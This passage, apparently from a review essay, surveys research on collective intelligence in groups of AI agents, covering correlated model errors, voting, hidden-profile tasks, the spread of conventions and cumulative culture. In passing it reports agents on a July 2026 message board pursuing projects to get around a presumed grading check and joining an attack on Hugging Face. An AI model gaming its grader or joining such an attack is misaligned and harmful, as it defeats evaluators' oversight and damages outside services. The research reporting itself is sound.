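Easier tasks had similar results. In 103 posts, the researchers posed a school-level maths problem and put the necessary facts in separate comments from different accounts. Other agents ignored 93 of these posts. On the remaining ten, 12 comments attempted a solution and 11 were correct. The researchers also started 50 counting games, in which an agent only had to reply with the next number. Thirty-five got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, six of which continued the count correctly.

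The agents that tried the maths problems could clearly combine facts from several sources. But most agents never tried, and they had little reason to, because a stranger's exam question had nothing to do with their own goals. Comparing them with models that were asked to answer therefore measures willingness as well as ability. The failure also extended beyond the test posts. Across Moltbook, discussions rarely went beyond one round of replies, even under popular posts.

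A large population is therefore not enough for collective problem-solving. The July 2026 board had fewer than a thousandth as many members as Moltbook, but its agents answered one another constantly. They faced similar obstacles and were looking for the same information. Eichhorn and colleagues similarly found, under controlled conditions, that agents exchanged more messages once they discovered that they were working on the same functions.

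### The collective intelligence factor

The difference between Moltbook and a good team raises the question of whether some groups are better than others at almost everything. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists describe with a general intelligence factor. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for human groups. According to *Superminds Test*, this factor predicted a group's performance on a wide variety of tasks and depended more on members' sensitivity to one another and how they interacted than on their individual ability.

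Christoph Riedl and colleagues supported the idea in 2021 with data from many more groups, but other psychologists dispute it. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued in 2017 that the evidence for a single factor was weak. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that the intelligence of individual members explained most of the differences between groups in their experiments.

The studies of AI agents have not settled which view fits them better. Testing for a general factor means giving many different groups the same varied tasks and checking whether the groups that do well on one also do well on the others. Sonnet 4.6 teams gained a lot on ARC-AGI-3 and nothing on Terminal-Bench, but this does not count against a general factor, because results from one kind of group don't show how different groups rank.

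Some evidence suggests that agents' ability to work together is partly separate from their ability to work alone. In Eichhorn and colleagues' function-fitting experiment, Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about the same alone, but only Argon gained much from a message board. Individual ability also seemed to matter, since the models that scored higher alone tended to post more. This evidence comes from a single type of task, and every group consisted of copies of one model. The human studies could compare groups with different mixes of people, and an equivalent test for agents would need groups that mix models.

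## How groups of agents combine facts and judgements, and share errors

Agents gained most from working together on tasks where they could test each step, because one member's success was enough for everyone. Many questions can't be tested this way, so members have to combine what they know and believe by voting or discussion. The result then depends heavily on whether they make the same mistakes.

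### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the basic result about voting in 1785. It applies when a group chooses between two options by majority and each member has the same probability p, greater than one half, of picking the right one. The votes must also be independent, so that one member's mistake gives no clue about whether another is mistaken. A larger group is then more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. With p = 0.6, the figures are as follows.

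| Members | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

If p is below one half, voting makes matters worse, and more so as the group grows.

Copies of a model share their training, so their votes are unlikely to be independent. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to run many copies and count their votes.

### What correlated errors do to a group

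Suppose that n agents each estimate a number. Their errors all have the same variance v, a measure of how widely they scatter, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the group's average is then

(n × v + n(n − 1) × ρ × v) / n² = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The first term in the bracket comes from the agents' individual errors, and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents. If m agents made independent errors, the variance of their average would be v / m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the group is worth:

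m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, ten agents are worth 2.7 independent ones, 100 are worth 3.26, and 1,000 are worth 3.33. The equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, so agents beyond the first few dozen add almost nothing.

This formula measures how steady a group's judgement is, which differs from how often it is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a very large vote goes wrong only on questions where some shared influence makes the typical member more likely to be wrong than right. If agents that are right 60% of the time on average are right 65% of the time on half the questions and 55% on the other half, a large enough vote gets nearly every question right. If they are right 90% of the time on one half and 30% on the other, the same vote gets only half the questions right, which is worse than asking one agent.

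Voting among copies of one model reveals the answer that the model gives most often. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, as copies are added, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which this most frequent answer is correct.

The same problem limits how well the jury theorem applies to people. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are in tension. Independence is plausible if we consider a single question and hold fixed all the evidence the voters share. But on some questions that evidence is misleading, and then the voters are no longer competent.

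### How alike models' errors are

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the recorded answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. This agreement was somewhat higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

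Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this means for voting. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

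independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely ahead of the best single model at 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, apart from one unstable method.

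Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the models. The comparison favours people because the human majority also defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. Some of the models' "errors" may be on disputed sentences, but ambiguity explains little of the correlation between their errors, because the models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters even on sentences where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

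*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports the most extreme figure, from a test in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made trading calls on shares. The correctness of their calls had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The task may partly explain this, because forecasters who nearly always expect prices to rise are right and wrong on the same days, even if they reason differently.

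Mixing model families may do little to stop models from accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on whether claims were true. Their main method was to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly.

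The arithmetic explains why. If each of two models accepts a false claim with probability p, both accept it with probability

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

If two models each have an error rate p of 0.2 and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.36, the chance that both are wrong is 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving p to 0.1 and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate second model usually helps more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

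Averages over pairs of models can also understate the risk that all the models fail together. Any scheme that selects one of the models' answers fails on a question that they all get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) counted such questions for 67 models. On open-ended problems, estimates based on pairwise correlations were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On a multiple-choice version of the same science questions, there were hardly any that all 67 models got wrong, perhaps because at least one model in a group that size guesses correctly.

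### Copies that make the same choice

Similar agents can cause trouble by making the same choices, even on tasks with no right answer. Anthropic reports that 18 of 30 agents starting a game-building project named their branch "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. In another experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and over half built either a compiler or a program for drawing realistic light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

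The same tendency did more damage than a shared name when agents competed for something scarce. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,000 requests per accepted job. Asking more often is sensible for one agent facing a busy queue, but it fails when every agent does it, and copies in the same position are likely to respond the same way.

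People also rush for scarce things, but Anthropic did not run the experiment with people for comparison. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in the experiment, because they will come from different developers and have different contexts. The July 2026 board gives some reason for caution about this, since agents there had different tasks and still started two boards on the same day.

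### Does diversity beat ability?

If the best agents all fail together, a team of weaker but more varied agents might do better. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page make this argument about problem solvers in general, using simulations and a theorem in which a randomly selected team outperforms a team of the best individuals. In the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), Page says this happens because the best problem solvers tend to think alike.

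The theorem assumes that no member of the pool always succeeds alone, but wherever one gets stuck, another can make progress. A large enough random team then always reaches the best solution. But a team of the top performers from a huge pool ends up as copies of the single best member, which all get stuck in the same places.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls the arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics. The assumptions nearly contain the conclusion, because a team of clones that sometimes fails has to lose to a team that by definition never does. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeated the simulations and reached a more moderate conclusion. Diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models are not reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

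The assumption that a team can consist of clones is the least realistic one about people, but it is nearly true of AI agents. An operator can pick the best model and run 30 copies of it, though each copy may answer a little differently. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which supports Page's explanation.

But the voting results favour ability over variety. On two of Kohli's three sets of sentences, the best single model clearly beat the panel of nine, by 84.2% to 77.7% on one of them. Using the best model requires knowing in advance which one it is. Variety seems more useful in a search, where one new idea is enough, than in a vote, where a minority loses even when it is right.

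### What discussion does to independence

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as crime figures and the length of a border. Some students then saw the others' estimates and could revise their own. Their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. Someone looking at the final answers could have mistaken the agreement for a sign of accuracy.

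Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found something similar in teams of up to 30 agents. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading its teammates' answers. For comparison, other agents reread only their own answers or read answers to unrelated questions.

On hard arithmetic problems, thirty agents that read one another's answers ended with the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers, while agents that reread only their own work kept about 6. On multiple-choice questions, the agents agreed almost completely before the discussion began, so it could do little to reduce variety.

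Less variety does no harm if the agents converge on the correct answer, and on the arithmetic problems more agents switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But most of the apparent benefit of debate came from agents rereading their own answers. Reconsidering alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and discussion changed the result by no more than three points.

Only teams that mixed three models avoided the limit on variety. This is consistent with the small effect that Gorbett and colleagues found from mixing model families, since two wrong answers can differ from each other. The models in the main debate experiments were all small by current standards, and larger ones may argue better.

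### Hidden profiles

Voting and averaging rely on each member already having a judgement worth counting. This fails in a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option and each decisive fact is known to only one member. This design makes the members' errors correlated, so adding votes will not help unless members first exchange what they know.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which a group of four must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, beyond a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has a school that offers no privacy. They also know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, but that there is also a driveway. Each member also has one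 fact that the others don't.

| Member | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

No single fact rules out any of the options. A high river is still below the bridge, and a truck on its way to the tunnel sounds like good news. Facts 1 and 2 together mean the bridge will flood, and facts 3 and 4 together mean there is a fire in or near the tunnel, so only North Hill is left. The members do not know that their information differs, so each has to mention something that seems unimportant before anyone can see why it matters.

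Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile method in 1985 with students choosing a candidate for student president. Most groups picked the best candidate when every member had all the information, but fewer than a quarter did when the information was split among members. In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 such studies, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information. Members mostly discussed information they already shared.

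Li and colleagues gave three scenarios to people and to GPT-4.1 agents. They then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and ran it with 15 models. Anthropic ran its own test in 2026, in which groups of four chose between two options.

| Group | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three scenarios | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same scenarios | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
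| 15 models on HiddenBench, average | 8 to 22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on HiddenBench | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | not reported | about 85% | near 100% |
| Other models, Anthropic's test | not reported | 17 to 36% | near 100% |

On the shared scenarios, discussion closed about half of the gap for people (26 of 48 points) and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1 agents. The agents used the facts better than the people did but were worse at obtaining them.

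In Anthropic's test, the groups that scored 17 to 36% did worse than guessing between the two options, which would be right half the time, so they were following the misleading evidence they shared. With 400 trials per model, the gap between these groups and Mythos 5 is too large to be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence. Li and colleagues found no reliable link with a model's size or its accuracy when working alone, but they tested older models from other companies. The other models in Anthropic's test also scored near 100% when one agent held all the facts, so the solo test did not measure whatever Mythos 5 did better in a group.

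### Why the facts stay hidden

A group might fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts or because nobody combines them. To find out which, Li and colleagues made each agent's first message include everything it knew. On 18 tasks, scores rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. The agents could evidently combine the facts once they saw them.

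Asking agents to share facts was less effective than forcing them to. In the three original scenarios, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised their accuracy from 23% to 47%, and telling them that others might know different things raised it to 37%. Longer discussions did not consistently improve accuracy, which peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20.

A simple procedure did much better. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 groups using this procedure reached 80% on the 18 tasks, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed.

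Discussion helped larger groups less, adding 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one in groups of seven. The larger groups worked on newly written tasks, which may explain part of the decline, but larger groups also have more private facts to bring out and more members repeating the shared ones.

Agents on the July 2026 board seem to have had less of this trouble. Wijk and colleagues describe agents posting discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, possibly because they knew they had different tasks and had seen different things. An agent in a hidden-profile task has no sign that the others have seen different things, and its one private fact looks like common knowledge.

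### Whom to believe

In a hidden profile, the group has to listen to a single member whose fact contradicts the consensus, but when a source is unreliable, the group may have to disregard such a member. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world. One scout told lies that affected the decisions, and nobody warned the listener that any source might be false.

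The overlap made the lies detectable, because an honest scout would eventually contradict the liar. A listener that dropped any scout contradicted by two others would soon be using only honest reports. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 continued to make about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

Siding with the majority works in the scout test, where three of the four sources are honest, but fails in a hidden profile, where the majority starts out wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would solve one problem but worsen the other. One rule works in both cases, which is to ask what evidence a claim rests on and whether anyone can check it. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, so the two abilities are compatible.

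Another problem on the July board was that anyone could post under any name. On July 13 one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action it had not intended. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers confirm that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents with published keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. Some agents checked the signatures, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking. Signatures also don't protect against honest mistakes, and the board's members sincerely held their most important false belief.

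### Two false beliefs on the July board

After reading the published description of the benchmark, the agents wrongly concluded that the grader would check how they had reached an answer as well as the answer itself. According to Wijk and colleagues, projects to get around this imaginary check probably made up most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face. The belief lasted throughout the period the investigators studied.

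A false belief about the unexplained resets of the agents' virtual computers lasted a much shorter time. On July 9 one agent announced that the resets were periodic, gave a time for the next wave, and urged others to prepare. The wave did not come, and other agents quickly rejected the theory.

The same agents, using the same board, corrected one mistake but not the other, so general carefulness cannot explain the difference. The forecast gave a time, and every agent still running could see for itself whether a reset had occurred. Those observations took little effort to report and were largely independent of one another and of the agent that made the forecast.

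The belief about grading had none of these advantages. An agent was graded only after its run ended, when it could no longer tell the others what had happened. Attempts to get information back from grading revealed very little. The belief also discouraged the most direct test, submitting an answer, because an agent that expected to fail the imagined check had reason to delay.

Agreement on the board about the strict grader was weaker evidence than it seemed. Hundreds of agents repeated the claim, but together they provided little more evidence than a single reading of the document it came from. Agents running similar models had read that same document, and newcomers learned of the strict grader from agents that had already accepted it, as PHASEONE10841's successor did.

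Even a testable forecast can do harm before it can be checked. Later that week, some agents hurried their work because of another agent's incorrect forecast of resets, and the error became clear only after they had changed their plans.

Appointing a member to disagree is a common remedy for premature consensus, but it has mixed results with agents. In HiddenBench scenarios, telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to be adversarial raised the group's accuracy from 23% to 49%. The same change lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%, because they had already been exchanging facts well. A dissenter helps most when someone in the group has the missing evidence. On the question of grading, a dissenter could have pointed out that the published description might not match OpenAI's own set-up, but no agent on the board had a result that would have settled the argument.

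## How techniques and conventions spread and build up

Newcomers to the July 2026 board picked up both useful techniques and the false belief about grading from agents that were already there. The spread of a practice or belief therefore doesn't by itself show that a group is getting better at anything.

Diffusion is the spread of a technique, such as a script for decoding files, to more and more agents. The script works for one agent even if no other agent uses it, whereas a convention, such as driving on the left, is worth following only because others follow it. Cumulative improvement happens when learners add to what they learned from others, until the result is better than any of them could have found alone. A technique can reach every agent without improving, and a group can keep a convention for years even though another would serve it better.

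### How fast a technique can spread

The simplest model of diffusion comes from the study of epidemics. Let N be the number of agents and I the number that have adopted a technique. Each adopter passes it on at a rate β, but this makes a difference only when it meets an agent that has not yet adopted it, and such agents are a share 1 − I/N of the group. The number of adopters therefore grows at the rate

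dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N).

Growth is nearly exponential at first, fastest when half the group has adopted, and slow near the end. If one agent starts, the number of adopters after a time t is

I = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βt)).

Suppose that 1,200 agents share a board and that the number of adopters at first doubles every hour, so that β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per hour. Half the agents have adopted when e^(βt) reaches 1,199, which takes about 10.2 hours. Adoption reaches 10% after about seven hours and 90% only 6.3 hours later.

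The July board grew faster than the model at first, then slower. The model gives 8 agents after three hours and 61 after six, while Wijk and colleagues counted 53 and 76. To reach 53 in three hours, the number of agents would have to double about every half hour. Over the next three hours, growth slowed to a rate that would double the number in nearly six hours. The total did not reach about 1,200 until July 13.

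Part of the explanation is that the pool of possible members changed. OpenAI started more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, so many of the late arrivals could not have joined earlier. Agents also came across the board by themselves while looking through the package store, which is not contagion in the model's sense. In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass allowed for independent adoption in a model of how new products sell:

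dI/dt = (a + βI/N)(N − I).

Here a is the rate at which agents adopt without influence from earlier adopters. When a = 0, the model reduces to the logistic model. When β = 0, there is no contagion, but a pool of 94 agents that each found the board at a steady rate would still produce 53 adopters after three hours and 76 after six. The two counts therefore cannot show how much of the early growth was due to contagion.

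The spread of the attack on Hugging Face is easier to interpret, because new arrivals cannot explain it. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after an agent confirmed the discovery that made the attack possible. In the logistic model, that rise takes just over five times the initial doubling time. Joining peaked about four hours after the discovery. But most agents did not need to hear of the discovery from a neighbour, since any agent reading the board could see the announcement.

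How an agent presents a technique may also affect whether it spreads. One technique spread after an agent posted it as a package with instructions, while earlier unpackaged versions had not. The investigators are not certain that the packaging made the difference.

### How mailboxes caught on

Agents on the July board began their messages with the letters "zz". Their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so this prefix put messages ahead of the store's ordinary contents. PHASEONE10841 may have got the idea from a software repository whose name started that way. Other prefixes could have worked too, but once the early messages used "zz", any agent that wanted to be noticed had a reason to use it.

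Mailboxes, which were folders where others could leave messages for a particular agent, had a slower start. By the evening of July 9, the board's top-level list of entries had grown to 14 megabytes. At 21:13 UTC, an agent called AIC71C created a mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever left a message there.

About five hours later, an agent called 23619E ran into trouble with the same long list and created an inbox. Wijk and colleagues believe that it invented the idea independently. It posted instructions for using the inbox, and a few minutes later tried to leave a reply in the inbox of 23619B, an agent with the same task. That inbox did not exist, because no other agent had taken up the idea yet. 23619B sent its first message to 23619E's inbox another five hours later, and eventually made its own.

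The first documented case of an unrelated agent copying 23619E's invention came about eight hours later. The agent looked into an inbox that another agent had created seven minutes earlier, reasoned that listing its own inbox would return fewer entries than listing the whole board, and created one. Its inbox eventually collected 124 entries. By the end of July 13, about 19,500 entries on the board had used mailboxes.

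AIC71C's failure is weak evidence against its mailbox idea, because a mailbox is useless if no other agent uses it. AIC71C had asked another agent to leave a single result there if convenient. 23619E kept exchanging messages with a partner on the same task, and two agents are enough to keep an inbox in use. This difference may explain why only 23619E's attempt survived, but two cases are too few to establish this.

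A rising count does not by itself show that agents are copying each other. Agents invented the mailbox at least twice, and may well have done so more often, since similar agents were struggling with the same long list. Someone who saw only the number of mailboxes would probably conclude that one invention was spreading. The investigators could identify a case of copying because the transcript recorded what the agent had looked at before it acted.

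### Conventions in controlled groups

In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported a laboratory experiment in which populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents started with no shared convention. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on a single name. The operator had rewarded agreement within pairs, so only the spread of one convention across the population was spontaneous.

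Populations tended to settle on certain names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them. Suppose fresh agents choose A and B equally often, but abandon B slightly more readily than A after a mismatch. Over many rounds, this difference could lead the whole population to settle on A. Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss a bias that appears only when they interact.

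Ashery and colleagues also found that a large enough committed minority, which always used a different name, could overturn an established convention, though the size needed varied between models. In an experiment on people, published in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues put the tipping point at about a quarter of the group.

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave agents no reward for agreeing. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others' current choices and chose again, until each had done so about ten times. The agents had no memory and were not prompted to follow the majority.

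Let m be the first option's lead as a share of the group, so that a split of 30 to 20 among 50 agents gives m = 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent chose the first option closely followed

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(f × m)),

where tanh is a standard S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call f the majority force. With f = 1 and a split of 30 to 20, P is 60%, which is just the option's present share. With f = 3 it is 77%, so a small lead tends to grow. If f is below 1, a lead tends to disappear.

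Complete agreement needs a stronger force, because one stray agent is enough to break it. When everybody has chosen the same option, an agent that chooses again will stray with probability

1 / (1 + e^(2f)).

With f = 2 this is 1.8%, or about one agent in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. To keep the expected number of strays below about one, f has to exceed half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

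For most models, the majority force also weakened as groups grew, so each had a group size beyond which complete agreement became very unlikely. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models generally had higher limits. All these models are now old.

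The study compares the limits with Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with only about 150 to 300 others. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents saw only lists of choices. De Marzo told Öz that "a basic ingredient is in place", but did not say that agents can already work together on complex tasks. The set-up also gave each agent a complete, current list of everyone's choices, which an agent on a crowded message board rarely has.

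Following the majority is useful when a group has to settle on a file format and any format will do. In a hidden profile, the same tendency would help keep the group on the wrong option.

### The collective brain

Improvement starts with someone who departs from what the group already does. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of how the size of a population affects its ability to keep and improve such departures. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount a, but the copies vary with a spread s, and a lucky few turn out better. In each generation, average skill changes by

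s × (ln N + 0.577) − a.

Skill grows only if the number of learners, N, is larger than e^(a/s − 0.577), where a is the typical loss and s is the spread. If the typical loss is five times the spread, the population needs at least 84 learners, and if it is seven times the spread, over 600. Larger populations have more chances of a lucky improvement, which everyone in the next generation can then try to copy.

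Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania appear to have lost bone tools and other complex techniques after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not show the link between population size and complexity that such models require.

Also in 2016, Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich extended the argument to innovation in general. According to their collective brain hypothesis, inventions come mainly from people recombining and slightly improving what others already know. The rate of invention therefore depends less on exceptional individuals than on how many people are connected, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much they differ.

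An experiment that Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues published in 2014 supports the claim about connections. Ten successive "generations" of participants learned to use an unfamiliar image-editing program. Skill rose steadily from one generation to the next when each participant could learn from five members of the previous generation, but it did not rise when each could learn from only one. By the tenth generation, everyone with five teachers outperformed everyone with one.

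For AI agents, the quantities in Henrich's formula would be different. An agent that copies a working file exactly loses nothing, so a is close to zero and even a tiny group can improve. But copies of one model tend to produce similar variations, which makes the spread, s, small. With a = 0, going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the gain per generation by only 1.8, while doubling s doubles it. The formula also assumes learners vary independently, so it probably overstates what adding more copies of the same model would achieve.

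Researchers disagree about whether more connections between members always help a group solve problems. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups of problem solvers in 2007 and found that well-connected groups improved faster, but that poorly connected ones did better in the long run. In a well-connected group, everyone soon copied the same early success and stopped exploring. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this on people in 2012, in 256 online experiments with groups of 16. The better-connected groups did better, even on a problem designed to favour poorly connected ones. People decided for themselves when to copy and when to explore, and the network affected those decisions in ways earlier researchers had not anticipated.

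In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found the opposite with a different task. Partly connected groups reached complex solutions that fully connected groups of the same size never reached, because they maintained a wider variety of solutions. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. If a problem has one good solution, spreading a promising lead quickly helps everyone. But if the best solution combines two techniques that each take a long time to develop, a group in which everyone copies the first success will develop only one of them.

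An early test on language models is consistent with Derex and Boyd's findings. In 2024, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues had groups of models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to create new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than fully connected groups. Partial connection should help in a game like this because progress depends on combination.

Copying also reduced variety among the skill files studied by Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques. The July board was nearly fully connected, because any agent could read any message, and most of its activity soon centred on one attack. Splitting the board into sections with occasional contact might have preserved more approaches but slowed the spread of news.

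### What remains when a run ends

What an agent learns outlasts its run only if it is in storage, in other agents' contexts, or in the training of a later model. On the July board, agents sometimes lost part of their memory before their run ended, because resetting an agent's virtual computer returned the agent to an earlier state. Its messages stayed on the board, and one agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Other agents seem to have kept backup copies of their notes on the board because of these resets.

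Agents on the board introduced cryptographic signing on July 13. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board, adopted the practice, and sent many more signed messages than the first group. By then, many of the earlier agents were no longer running. A convention can therefore pass from one set of runs to another without an operator's help, as long as the record survives.

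*Governance by Design* (2026) describes ClawHub, a public registry of skills for agents that run the OpenClaw software. Any member can publish a skill there, and any agent can install it. The registry makes it very easy for skills to spread, and it holds over 10,700 packages, but that number doesn't measure whether later packages improve on earlier ones.

Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, tested whether anything would last if the storage itself decayed. Three agents shared a store for 100 cycles and forgot everything else at the end of each cycle. Letters and digits in the store became corrupted with a probability that depended on the age t of the entry in cycles:

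1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 10))).

This was about 3% at three cycles and 50% at ten. Once it passed 95%, at around 16 cycles, the software deleted the entry. The agents had no task beyond instructions to "explore and play" and to continue their work.

In all ten runs, the agents began to name entries after the cycle number, which helped later agents find recent work. They also reread old material, summarised it and wrote it out again. How well this preserved the text depended on the habits each group developed. Some groups kept adding to a few long entries, and 38 to 52% of what they read from storage was corrupt. Others wrote a new set of entries each cycle and read them in the next, which kept the figure between 5 and 18%. Some names the agents invented stayed in regular use for almost an entire run, long after the software had deleted the entries where they first appeared.

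Jones and Hauert call this culture in the anthropologist Dan Sperber's sense, in which ideas persist because people keep reconstructing them rather than copying them exactly. Their experiment had no group with a non-decaying store, so they could not tell whether decay caused the careful upkeep. The agents' contact with one another was also partly prompted, since one tool's description invited them to "discover agents you can collaborate with". The agents were writing stories and inventing worlds, with no score to show whether their work improved over time.

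### Improvement across generations

*TerraLingua* (2026) lists three mechanisms that cumulative culture requires: accurate transmission, retention of useful changes, and repeated refinement. It describes a simulated world designed to allow all three. Agents have to find food, have limited lifespans, and can reproduce. They can also leave texts that others may read and modify. Over time, these texts formed branching family trees, which the study calls consistent with cumulative culture.

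A family tree shows that one text descends from another, but not that it is better. The agents had no set objective, so there is no obvious scale for comparing early and late texts. A language model also did much of the interpretation, which risks the kind of error that Wijk and colleagues found in their own AI-written analysis.

Much simpler systems can improve from one generation to the next. The simulated navigators in *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges* had only a sense of the goal's direction, a tendency to stay close to a partner, and a memory for routes.

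*Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in artificial navigators who are social and memory-guided* (2022) paired experienced navigators with newcomers. The experienced navigators followed routes they remembered, while the newcomers' errors tended to be towards the goal, which pulled the pair that way. In *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, Cox and Adams (2026) found that a population of small neural networks could learn progressively better solutions by sharing their estimates selectively. Neither system needed language, so improvement across generations does not by itself imply sophisticated cooperation.

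Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents decided how much to give one another over ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation and payoffs rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

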